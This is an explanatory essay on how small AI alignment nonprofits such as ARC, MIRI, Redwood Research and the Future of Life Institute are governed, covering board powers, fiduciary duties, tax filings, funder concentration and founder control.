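# Boards, funder seats and accountability in small alignment nonprofits

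## How a small alignment nonprofit is governed

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers work at the companies that build these systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and others work at universities and government institutes. Small charities, several of them in Berkeley, California, do much of the independent work. A board of directors (called trustees in Britain) legally controls each charity. The board is usually a handful of people, most of them unpaid, and the charity's money usually comes from very few funders. Its governance is the rules and habits that determine who chooses the directors and who can step in when they do the job badly.

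The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, lists five full-time researchers, one operations employee and three directors. Paul Christiano, the executive director, is both a researcher and a director. The other two directors are Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another small charity.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older and larger. MIRI (2025) told donors that it did mainly technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to warning about a race to build superintelligent AI. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and projected a median budget of $8 million for 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests what new AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, began inside ARC. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat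 Research*, its entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns.

### The legal form

Founders in the United States normally set up a nonprofit corporation under state law. They then ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, to recognize it under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable, scientific and educational organizations, among others. A recognized organization pays no income tax on the money it raises for its mission, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it has no owners and nobody may take its profits. If it closes, its directors must pass any remaining assets to another charity or to government.

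Tax law divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations typically get their money from one family or company and face tighter rules, so a research group wants to be a public charity. The usual way to qualify is to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the general public, government or other public charities. Gifts from any one private donor count toward that third only up to 2 percent of total support, while a grant from another publicly supported charity generally counts in full. A group that falls short of a third can still qualify with a tenth if other facts support its case, such as having a board that represents the general public rather than a few donors.

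The test is based on which entity pays, which may not be the organization that chose the grant. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Coefficient Giving explains that several entities then award them. These include a public charity, a private foundation called Good Ventures, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity whose donors advise on where the money goes. A charity can therefore depend on one funder's judgment even when several entities pay its grants.

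In England and Wales a charity of any size registers with the Charity Commission, the government regulator. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators. A common form is the company limited by guarantee, which has no shares. Its members promise to pay a token sum if the company fails, and they can vote its directors in and out. Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several projects of the effective altruism movement, took this form in February 2012 and joined the register that November, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). In many such charities the directors, known as trustees, are also the only members, so no one else can vote them out.

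### What a board can do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and has served on many nonprofit boards, gives a sound description of the usual arrangement in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. Three to ten people sit on the board, most of them with jobs elsewhere, and they meet every few months. The chief executive runs the organization and largely sets the agenda for the meetings, but works for the board. A majority of directors can do more or less anything, including dismissing the chief executive, adding or removing directors, and dissolving the organization. A charity's bylaws, its internal rulebook, may require a larger majority for some of these decisions, and dissolution involves legal formalities.

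The board exercises its power as a body, so a single director who is unhappy with the chief executive can ask questions and call for a vote but cannot give orders to the staff. The officers (the president, treasurer and secretary) carry out the board's decisions and sign its papers, and they are not necessarily directors. At ARC, the president, Christiano, is also a director, but the treasurer and secretary are not, so they have no vote on the board.

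Unless ARC's bylaws require more, any two of its three directors could replace its executive director, rewrite its mission within the bounds of charity law, elect a fourth director, or transfer its assets. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile in a database of grantmakers, lists a transfer of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR as a program spin-off. Karnofsky argues that directors should never leave it to the chief executive to decide whether to transfer major activities and assets to an organization outside the board's control, because the board then has less to govern.

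A business corporation also has a board with these powers, but its shareholders own the company, gain or lose money depending on its results, and can elect other directors if they are dissatisfied. A charity has no shareholders. Some charities, such as clubs and professional societies, have voting members who elect the board, but small research groups seldom do. They usually have a self-perpetuating board, whose members alone appoint and remove its members. Karnofsky says these directors have "zero accountability", and he means it literally, because only the other directors can dismiss a director. He writes from experience and names no cases. His point about the legal mechanics doesn't depend on cases, but it leaves out the courts and regulators.

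A charity's purpose is supposed to outlast the changing wishes of its donors and staff, and a self-perpetuating board can protect that purpose because nobody can buy the board or vote it out. Directors with other jobs and little information may not use that power, however. Much also depends on who picked the first directors, usually the founder.

### The duties of care and loyalty

Under American law, directors owe the organization two main duties. The duty of care requires them to be informed and to use reasonable judgment, and it governs how they decide far more than what they decide. A director who skips meetings and approves a budget without reading it breaches this duty. Courts generally decline to second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, so a director who reads the papers, asks sensible questions and then backs a project that fails has not breached it.

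The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in the nonprofit's interests and no one else's. It forbids them to steer a contract to a spouse's company or to take an opportunity that belonged to the nonprofit for personal profit. It also binds a director who has no money at stake but has obligations to another organization, which becomes awkward when that organization is the nonprofit's main funder.

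British trustees have much the same obligations in different words. The Charity Commission covers care by telling them to inform themselves sufficiently, weigh all the relevant factors, ignore irrelevant ones, and reach a decision within the range open to a reasonable board. It covers loyalty by requiring them to act in good faith and only in the charity's interests, and to manage their conflicts of interest. Trustees must also act within their powers, which means keeping to what the charity's governing document allows.

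### Who can enforce them

Few people can enforce the duties of a charity's directors in court. An alignment charity is meant to benefit the public at large, but members of the public generally cannot sue over how directors run it, and employees and donors usually cannot either. A fellow director often can. Otherwise, in the United States, enforcement is up to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who represents the public in charity matters. An attorney general can demand records, sue to recover misspent money and ask a court to remove directors.

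The IRS enforces only the conditions of the tax exemption and does not judge whether directors were careful. If insiders receive excessive pay or other improper benefits, it can tax them on the excess, starting at 25 percent, and can also tax managers who knowingly approved the payment. In serious cases it can revoke the exemption.

The Charity Commission registers, advises and investigates charities. It can open a statutory inquiry, compel trustees and third parties to hand over documents, and in serious cases suspend or remove trustees. Its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK ran from December 2022 to May 2024 and ended with a public report. How often any of these authorities examines a charity with six employees is covered under outside checks.

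### What Form 990 discloses

For most outsiders, the best source of information about an American charity's board is Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS and that anyone may read. Organizations with $200,000 or more in revenue or $500,000 or more in assets must file the full form, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Smaller ones file a shorter version, and those with revenue under $50,000 need only send a brief electronic notice.

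On the full form, a charity must name everyone who served as a director or officer during the year and state what it paid them. Redwood's return for 2024 lists four directors: Nathaniel Thomas (the chair), Ammon Bartram, Ajeya Cotra and Shlegeris (the chief executive, whose first name appears as Michael). Cotra left in August, so the board had three members, including the chief executive, for the rest of the year. Shlegeris received a salary of about $272,000, and the other directors were paid nothing.

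In the governance section of its IRS return, the charity reports how many voting directors it has, how many of them are independent, and whether any directors, officers or key employees have family or business ties to one another. It must also state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether it keeps minutes, whether directors received the return before the charity filed it, and how it sets its chief executive's pay.

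In ordinary use, an independent director is one who is not paid by the nonprofit and has no family or business tie to it or its leaders. The nonprofit's annual IRS return uses a narrower test, based mainly on pay from the charity and certain transactions with it. A director who co-owns an unrelated business with the chief executive can still count as independent, though the charity has to report the relationship in a separate answer. A charity that takes every extension files its return ten and a half months after its year ends. Public charities report their large donors' names to the IRS but may withhold them from the published copy.

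### Where the money comes from

The funders' own figures fill part of that gap. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors supplied over $200 million across all causes in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

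The other established funders are modest by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a yearly round in which a panel of evaluators recommends grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, all on behalf of a single donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the amount that went to AI at about $29 million. For 2026 the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million.

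Funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is harder to estimate. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, credits Longview with $198 million toward reducing AI risk. The essay also puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding since 2017 at about $336 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 alone, so the Longview figure is a rough indication at best.

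The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, is a large new funder. It expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year, but that sum also has to cover jobs, community programs and curing diseases. The part that matters to alignment charities was still at an early stage in 2026. The foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* was for a founding grantmaker (the person who investigates and recommends grants) for independent testing and safety research.

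Having more funders would not necessarily give a nonprofit independent sources of money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes, like those of AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, depend heavily on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a similar point about future funding. If that is right, a crash in AI shares would hit several of a nonprofit's donors at once.

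A charity can depend entirely on one funder. Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, started with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Coefficient Giving as its "sole funder to start". The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

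Redwood's accounts show that it depends on a few large gifts. It took in $13.9 million in 2021, when it spent $2.3 million, and $10.0 million in 2023. In 2024 its revenue was $22,060 and it spent $2.9 million, drawing on its reserves. In November 2025 it received $36 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That grant was about twelve times Redwood's 2024 spending and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for over 80 projects combined, so Redwood could hardly have replaced it by applying elsewhere. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

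Charities try to widen their donor base. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers some of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give, partly to make grantees more independent. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, had such a pledge. MIRI claimed the whole match but raised only a little over $1.8 million toward a target of $6 million, and it relied on $10 million in reserves to keep operating.

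A grant gives a funder influence over whether a nonprofit can still pay its staff in two years, though it gives no vote on the board. That influence may rest with a few people. At Coefficient Giving, according to Oehlsen, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

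## Why thin boards struggle to oversee the chief executive

A funder can decline to renew a grant, but only the directors can replace the chief executive. To use that power well, they need to know how the chief executive is doing, and in a small charity they learn this mostly from the chief executive. A thin board has few members, little time and no other source of information. Many conscientious people sit on thin boards, and the trouble usually starts in routine meetings, well before anyone behaves badly.

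### One board cycle

A hypothetical research charity has twelve employees and a board that meets every three months. In January, two of its senior researchers decide that the chief executive changes the research plan too often, and both start looking for other jobs.

The chief executive's agenda for February covers last year's accounts, this year's budget, a talk on a new result and an office lease, but not the researchers' discontent. The chief executive may not know about it, or may know and expect to smooth things over. The most important fact about the charity can be left off the agenda without any deceit, because the chief executive chooses the topics and this one is about the chief executive.

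Staff then write the board papers, and they leave out a good deal when they summarize. A line on staffing, for example, can accurately report twelve people in post and no departures. Directors who see only finished documents can check whether the numbers add up, but they can't easily tell what was omitted. ARC's account of how it prepares its annual return, republished by the nonprofit tax data website Siviq, describes a proper procedure in which the directors see the form last. Operations staff and an outside accounting firm complete it, the treasurer reviews it, and the directors then receive it electronically before filing.

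At the meeting, staff give presentations and the directors ask about them. One of the unhappy researchers presents the new result with the chief executive at the table, and says nothing about leaving. The directors approve the budget, but the minutes don't show whether they examined it carefully or just glanced at it.

One researcher resigns in March. The directors hear about it in May from the chief executive, who explains, correctly, that the researcher had a better offer. They have no other account to compare with this one, and a second researcher is about to leave.

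Boards make some decisions without meeting, which most states allow if every director consents in writing. This is quick, but it removes the discussion in which one director's doubt might have prompted another's.

Outside directors also spend few hours on the job. ARC's return for 2024 lists its outside directors at 15 minutes a week, or about 13 hours each for the year, in a year when ARC spent $9.1 million and spun off METR. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, lists one of its outside directors, Edwin Evans, at an hour a week. Charities estimate these hours themselves, probably without much care, and *Research Note* (2026), a paper in Nonprofit and Voluntary Sector Quarterly, warns that Form 990 data are unaudited. But even if ARC's figure were only a quarter of the true number, each director would have worked little more than one full-time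 week that year.

### Power without engagement

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that things go well when the person in charge has the power to decide, enough time to pay attention, clear responsibility for the result and something to lose if it goes badly. In his view, boards struggle because directors have more power than the chief executive but very little of the other three, while the chief executive has all four.

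Directors' responsibilities are especially unclear. The board as a whole answers for the charity, but often no particular director has the job of reading the accounts closely or finding out what the staff think, so each can assume that another is doing it. Company directors at least know that they are there to increase the company's value, whereas charity directors have only a mission statement, which they can interpret differently. In Karnofsky's example, a charity's mission is to help animals everywhere. One director might take that to mean as many animals as possible and want the charity to move into farm animals, while another might want it to go on helping the animals it has always helped, so the two would judge the same chief executive very differently.

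ARC's mission, to align future machine learning systems with human interests, leaves at least as much room for interpretation. Its directors have to judge whether a year of slow theoretical work was disappointing or about what anyone should have expected, and few people outside the field could help them.

Karnofsky thinks most boards slip into one of two habits by default. Some pester the chief executive about whatever happens to come up, while others approve everything, including the chief executive's choice of new directors. Both habits make sense for people who know little about the organization and can either react to what is in front of them or defer. Readers from more than one organization thought a draft of his essay was about their own, which is anecdotal but suggests the pattern is common.

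His claim that the board is the only reliable check on a nonprofit's chief executive goes too far for small charities. A major funder may investigate a grantee more thoroughly than the grantee's own directors do, and the chief executive has every reason to take the funder's questions seriously. But a funder has the most leverage when the charity is running out of money. In 2024, MIRI spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million, but still ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets. A charity with reserves like that can disappoint its funders for some time before it has to change anything, and until then whether to replace its chief executive is up to the board.

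### What directors should be watching

Karnofsky wants directors to concentrate on a short list of duties that they can't safely leave to the chief executive, and otherwise to stay out of the way.

The board's first responsibility is to judge the chief executive's performance. A charity can raise plenty of money while doing its work badly, so healthy finances don't prove that the chief executive is doing well. Directors should also closely examine anything that would reduce their own powers, such as a contract that gives an outside party a veto or a change to the bylaws. They should control who joins and leaves the board, so that the chief executive doesn't choose the people who judge their performance. They should also watch for damage that a new chief executive couldn't undo.

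His rough threshold for that kind of damage is a decision that raises the charity's chance of running out of money by ten percentage points, or one that doubles or halves the workforce. He doesn't think merely debatable spending needs the board's attention. He suggests reserving about an hour of full-board time a year for such risks as a starting point, and more if a third of the directors think something is serious. Even the 13 hours reported on ARC's return would cover that. Judging the chief executive takes longer, because it means talking to people other than the chief executive.

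His test of a good director follows from the main duty. A good director will get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would serve the mission. A friend of the chief executive who pays little attention to the charity will put off a necessary confrontation, while someone who only feels useful when objecting will start unnecessary ones. Most of the time, perhaps for years, the right behavior is to listen and nod, so it is hard to tell a good director from an idle one until the chief executive may need replacing.

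Charities often recruit board members for their fame, help with fundraising, or expertise in a narrow subject. Karnofsky would rather have people who care enough about the mission to have an unpleasant conversation. He gives major funders as an example, though a funder on the board also brings conflicts of interest.

He borrows a scheme for the board's relationship with the chief executive from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Under a green light, the chief executive makes the decisions and the directors only advise. A red light means that the board has decided it needs a new chief executive, even if the current one is still in the job and hasn't been told. Yellow means that the board has a real question about whether to stay at green. Hoffman thinks that inexperienced boards do their worst damage by drifting into yellow and staying there, so that the chief executive can neither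 act freely nor leave. Hoffman recommends that the directors agree that they are at yellow, agree on what would end it, and set a time limit.

The scheme is sensible, but it starts only once somebody has noticed a problem. The imaginary charity with the two departing researchers stayed at green because the directors heard nothing that would have made them consider yellow. When the chief executive is one of three board members, the other two also have to arrange to talk alone, and proposing that already signals doubt.

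Dismissing the chief executive is even harder at a research charity built around that person's ideas. There may be no plausible successor, in which case dismissal amounts to closing the charity and passing its money to another one. Directors can legitimately do that, but they will put it off longer than they would an ordinary replacement, and the chief executive knows this.

Staff could supply some of the missing information if they could reach the board without going through the chief executive. FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, allows this for serious misconduct. *We are committed to transparency* says that an employee who suspects illegal or dishonest conduct should report it to a supervisor, to the chief executive or, if neither is appropriate, to any director. The policy also forbids retaliation. It would cover fraudulent accounts, but it wouldn't help a researcher who thinks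 the chief executive is honest but not very good at the job, and the chief executive's competence is what the board most needs to judge.

### A board that did its reading

Better information wouldn't solve every problem. ALTER is a small nonprofit that works on AI policy, biosecurity and technical AI safety. Most of its directors attended one board meeting, having looked at the papers. The founder presented the budget, the funding and the plans for the coming year. The directors asked how work on standards would have any impact, doubted that ALTER should collaborate with organizations that don't share its aims, and suggested some related projects.

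The board set no direction at this meeting, though it was a good meeting by the usual measures. The directors responded to plans the founder had already made and didn't tell him what to put first or what to drop. ALTER's funders didn't set the direction either. They paid for broad areas of work, and the founder had chosen which grants to apply for and what to do within each area, so he had ended up with control that nobody had explicitly given him.

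He doesn't regard this as a failure by his directors, and he has a case. The hard part of exploratory research is deciding which questions are worth asking, and someone who works on them all week is better placed to decide than directors who meet a few times a year. A hospital or a large aid charity has a settled program and more to lose from drifting away from it, so its board has more reason to set priorities.

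It bothered him that everyone had influence over the strategy and no one clearly answered for it. If the strategy goes wrong, the directors can say they asked good questions, the funders can say they paid for an area of work, and the founder can say nobody objected. To leave strategy to the founder and still avoid this, a board would have to say that it is doing so and decide in advance what sort of result would make it reconsider.

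### How small the boards are

MIRI and ARC show the scale.

| Organization | Date | Directors | Independent | Staff on the board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | End of 2024 | 5 | 3 | 2 | MIRI's return |
| ARC | End of 2024 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Siviq |
| ARC | Current | 3 | Not stated | 1 | ARC's website |

ARC and MIRI both had an independent majority under the tax form's definition. California, ARC's legal home, comes close to requiring one by barring a charity from filling more than 49 percent of its board with people it pays for work other than serving as directors, or their close relatives. A board of three can therefore include one employee, and a board of five two. MIRI, a Georgia corporation, has a board with the same proportions.

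MIRI's chair, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also its head researcher. A chair would normally lead the board's review of the chief executive, but Yudkowsky works for the organization that the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, runs. ARC's return lists five people who served as directors at some point in 2024, but only three had a vote at the end of the year. A board that small with that much turnover can lose much of what its directors have learned about the organization.

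METR and FAR.AI both have board members who are not on staff. ProPublica's entry for METR lists Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, as an unpaid director. *Adam Gleave*, a page on the website METR used when it was called ARC Evals, lists him as an advisor and board member. FAR.AI's home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists Bri Treece as a board member.

Directors on small boards often give advice as well as oversight. The EA Good Governance Project, which advises charities connected with effective altruism, sees no great harm in this, though it notes that an advisor doesn't need a board seat. It objects more strongly to directors who keep the books, raise money or manage staff. Those directors end up overseeing their own work, but a young charity with gaps to fill will be tempted to ask them to do these jobs.

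Charity Navigator, which rates American charities for donors, looks for a board with an independent majority. It also looks for at least five independent directors at larger charities that rely on donations, but asks less of small ones. Neither MIRI nor ARC has five independent directors. Charity Navigator presumably uses this count because it is easy to check from a tax return, but five independent directors who all rely on what the chief executive presents to them are not much better informed than two.

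### The arithmetic of absence

Board size matters when directors are absent, because a board can act only if enough directors are present to form a quorum. The usual legal default is that a majority of the directors forms a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Bylaws can change both rules within limits.

| Directors | Needed for a quorum | Absences that stop the board | Fewest votes that can pass a motion |
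|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A three-person board cannot act if two members are absent. A board of five can still act with two absent, and two votes are then enough to dismiss the chief executive or approve a merger. Adding a fourth director to a board of three does not let it function with more members absent, and it adds the possibility of a tie. Effective Ventures at one stage had boards of three and four members.

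Recusal, when a director withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest, can leave a small board unable to act. Delaware's corporation statute and New York's nonprofit statute both let a board count a conflicted director toward the quorum, but a recused director still doesn't vote. On a board of three with one director away and one recused, the two directors present make a quorum, but the one remaining vote is not a majority of two, so the motion fails. If the recused director leaves the meeting and no longer counts as present, the board loses its quorum. A board of five with one director away and one recused can still pass a motion if the other three all agree.

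California is stricter when a director stands to gain financially from a deal with the charity. The board's approval protects the deal only if a majority of all the directors in office vote for it, not counting the interested director's vote. That requires both of the other directors on a board of three, or three of the other four on a board of five. Looser rules apply to a director whose only conflict is a duty to another organization. That kind of conflict may well be more common in alignment, where many directors also work for a funder or another charity.

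### Whether more directors would help

Research on board size gives no clear target. David Yermack's *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (1996) found that, in a sample of large American firms, those with smaller boards had higher market valuations. But *Nonprofit Boards* (2012), by Rajesh Aggarwal, Mark Evans and Dhananjay Nanda, found that charities with larger boards did better at fundraising and spent more on their programs, though they tied their chief executives' pay less closely to performance.

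Little of this carries over to an alignment charity. A museum's board members give money and ask their friends for more, so a bigger board can pay for itself. An alignment charity gets most of its money from a few professional grantmakers, who are unlikely to be swayed by the addition of a well-connected director. The causation could also run the other way, since growing charities tend to recruit more directors. The amount a charity raises is also a poor measure of whether its board would notice a failing chief executive.

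There are good reasons to keep a board small. Three people can get on a call the same evening if a grant falls through and payroll is due in two weeks. Each of them knows there are too few others to hide behind. They can also know the work well, which matters a lot when the main question is whether the research is good. Karnofsky doubts that a meeting of more than ten people can be productive. For a year-old nonprofit with three employees, he thinks two or three people the founder trusts are enough. Ideally, the founder trusts them because they would fire the founder if necessary. He reasons that if such a board is inattentive, the worst result may be a modest budget spent badly.

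That argument applies only to small organizations, and some alignment charities have outgrown it. MIRI and METR each spend several million dollars a year, and a failure of oversight at METR could mislead people who rely on its tests of AI models as well as waste money. A board that suited three employees doesn't automatically change when the staff grows to thirty, and nothing in the yearly cycle of meetings requires anyone to consider whether it should.

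Finding more directors is hard because the work is unpaid, usually dull and occasionally very unpleasant. The people who understand alignment research well enough to judge it mostly have jobs at AI companies, funders or other alignment charities, and every new charity needs another board. Some of them therefore sit on more than one board, as Shlegeris does at Redwood and ARC, and Gleave at FAR.AI and METR. A founder who needs two directors to file the incorporation papers will probably ask friends, which the EA Good Governance Project concedes is often the easiest way to begin.

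## How founders keep control

Founder control is a founder's power, formal or informal, to decide who oversees them. A founder who asks friends to sign the incorporation papers is using this power, because those friends will judge the founder's work. Founder control can last a long time on a self-perpetuating board, where the members the founder picked choose all later members.

The Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014 and works to reduce risks from AI and nuclear weapons, has published enough to serve as an example. It is larger than most alignment charities and also makes grants. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities, according to its *Finances*.

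### Picking the first directors

Once the founder has named the first directors, nothing obliges the board to look for anyone new. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists five directors on the institute's first return, for 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Meia Chita-Tegmark; Viktoriya Krakovna; Anthony Aguirre; and Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants. The return for 2024 lists the same five, and they are still the board today. (The entry for 2020 names only three of them.)

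All five directors share responsibility for the institute's early decisions, and no return lists a director who joined later and could review those decisions afresh. Their long service doesn't prove that Tegmark controls the other four, and co-founders may argue freely with one another.

A board needs two things to loosen a founder's hold on its membership: fixed terms, and someone other than the founder to run the search for new directors. Fixed terms open up seats without anyone having to ask a friend to leave. If the founder runs the search, they can suggest all the candidates, and the charity replaces experienced directors with the founder's newer friends.

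### Taking a seat, or the chair

Unless the other directors arrange to meet alone, a founder with a board seat hears what they say about the founder's performance and can vote on it. A founder who chairs the board has more influence, because the chair usually calls the meetings, settles the agenda with the chief executive and leads the chief executive's review.

A founder can therefore stop running a charity without giving up control of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Tegmark as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive. Tegmark was still president on the institute's return for 2024. At a sister charity, the Future of Life Foundation, Aguirre replaced Tegmark as president in October 2022, according to its return on Siviq. Aguirre came from the founding group, and Tegmark stayed on both boards. At the institute, Aguirre now answers to a board that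 Tegmark chairs. A co-founder also chairs Redwood's board.

An outside chair would help, as would a session at every board meeting without the founder present. If the session is always on the agenda, nobody has to explain why they want one.

### Friends, relatives and employees

A board member who votes against the founder may lose a friendship if they are the founder's friend, or a job if they are an employee. A spouse also has a stake in the founder's income. These ties make it harder for even honest board members to oppose the founder.

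The Future of Life Foundation disclosed on its return that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. The table lists current titles at the institute and the pay reported on its 2024 return. The last column comes from the 2022 return, on Siviq, of the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity that now supplies most of the institute's money.

| Director | Current role | Pay for 2024 | Lightcone Foundation director in 2022 |
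|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Founder and chair | $457,840, from a related organization | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre | President and chief executive | $474,839 | Yes |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Board secretary | None | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Director | None | Yes |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Director | None | No |

In 2024, at most two of the five directors, Tallinn and Krakovna, were independent in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2022, the institute itself had paid three of its directors, Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark. California's 49 percent limit would have prohibited that on a board of five, but the institute is a Pennsylvania corporation.

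Tax returns are an unreliable guide to whether directors are independent. In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation had the same four directors, but one reported that a single director was independent and the other reported that all four were. Three of the four drew a salary from a related organization, which rules them out under the form's definition, so the correct count for both foundations appears to be one.

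A board with several such ties needs enough unconnected directors to make decisions when the others are recused. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), a director with a conflict must leave before the final discussion and vote, and deals with close relatives can count as conflicts. The policy also excludes anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from the institute from decisions about pay. If the institute were setting Tegmark's pay, these rules would exclude Tegmark, Aguirre and probably Chita-Tegmark. That would leave the decision to Tallinn and Krakovna, who have served alongside the other three since 2014.

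### The Swedish grant

A dispute over a proposed grant drew public attention to family ties. In 2022 the Nya Dagbladet Foundation in Sweden, which shared its leadership with a small online newspaper, asked the institute to fund a media project. Tegmark's brother had written for the newspaper. In August the institute sent a letter saying it had approved $100,000 and intended to pay promptly once the foundation had registered. In January 2023 Expo, a Swedish watchdog that investigates neo-Nazism, made the letter public and described the newspaper as pro-Nazi.

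The Future of Life Institute said in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) that it had turned the foundation down in November, a month before Expo contacted it, and had paid nothing. Under its seven-step process, the institute vets a proposal and tells the applicant that it intends to give a grant before it carries out further checks, offers a contract and pays. It said the further checks had revealed the newspaper's extremism. It also said the brother had written for free and would have received none of the grant. The institute conceded that its initial vetting was insufficient and promised more internal review, with external review in some cases.

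Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how much this settled. In *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism guessed that late checks usually cover formalities, such as whether a payment is legal, and concluded that something had gone badly wrong. Others thought critics owed the institute an apology. Shakeel Hashim, the center's head of communications, apologized for demanding an explanation too quickly but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far.

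The institute's account is consistent with a check that worked late, but the letter's wording fits poorly with the idea that serious scrutiny was still to come. The institute didn't explain who approved the letter, whether they knew about the brother, or whether Tegmark withdrew from the decision. The core leaders who had to answer for the episode were the institute's president, treasurer and secretary. All three were also directors, so only Tallinn and Krakovna could have reviewed it as directors outside management. About a year later, the institute adopted a conflict policy that covers the appearance of a conflict as well as financial interests. That policy would probably have required Tegmark to disclose the tie and leave the room.

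### Writing the bylaws

The founder usually supplies the first bylaws, often from a lawyer's template. Depending on the state, a nonprofit's governing documents can give a founder a permanent seat, let the founder appoint some of the directors, or require more than a majority to remove one. Small changes to these rules matter on a small board. For example, if the founder is one of five voting directors, raising the removal threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds, or four votes, reduces the number of allies the founder needs to keep the seat from two to one.

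Sometimes the law encourages overlapping boards. The Lightcone Foundation is a supporting organization, a kind of charity whose close tie to another charity substitutes for broad public support. One way to establish that tie is for the same people to control both. In 2022 the foundation reported that it shared a majority of its directors with the Future of Life Foundation, the charity it supported, and this overlap helped it qualify as a supporting organization.

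A new director has the best chance of changing rules that favor the founder before joining, while the founder still needs someone to accept the seat. The most useful changes are to let a simple majority remove the founder, with the founder excluded from the vote, and to deny the founder a veto over later amendments.

### Being the person funders trust

Grantmakers often fund a small research group because they trust its founder. A director who thinks the founder should leave therefore risks losing the group's funding, and may have met the grantmaker only through the founder. The board is in a stronger position if one of its outside directors talks to the main funders directly and can ask whether a grant would continue under a new leader. The group also needs enough reserves to pay the staff while the board looks for a successor.

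The Future of Life Institute hardly needs outside funders to trust it. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a very large unconditional gift. The institute reported $670.5 million in contributions that year, up from less than half a million the year before. It says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that part of the gift serves as an endowment. In 2025 almost all of its revenue, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, according to the institute's *Financial Statements*. In 2022 all four of the foundation's directors were also directors of the institute, and Aguirre still sits on both boards.

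The institute presents its endowment as a guarantee of independence, and the money does protect it from donors who might want to steer its work. But the endowment also means that no outside funder can require better oversight as a condition of the next grant, so any pressure for it would have to come from within the same small group.

### What staff saw

Staff may notice a failing leader well before the directors do. In *2023 project on reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald gathered proposals for improving effective altruism organizations. For one part of the project, *Takes from staff at orgs with leadership that went off the rails* (2023), Julia Wise spoke with about eight people who had been staff or board members at organizations that changed leaders after something went seriously wrong. Some of the organizations were part of effective altruism and others had looser ties to it. Wise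 published the answers anonymously, some quoted and some paraphrased, and didn't say how many of the leaders were founders.

At one organization, the leader controlled who talked to whom, so senior staff with grievances took a long time to learn that their colleagues shared them. One person remembered feeling "kind of crazy" because whether an argument made sense depended on who was in the conversation. Someone else described young employees with few savings, whose income and friendships came from the same group. They were afraid of leaving and of what would happen if the organization collapsed.

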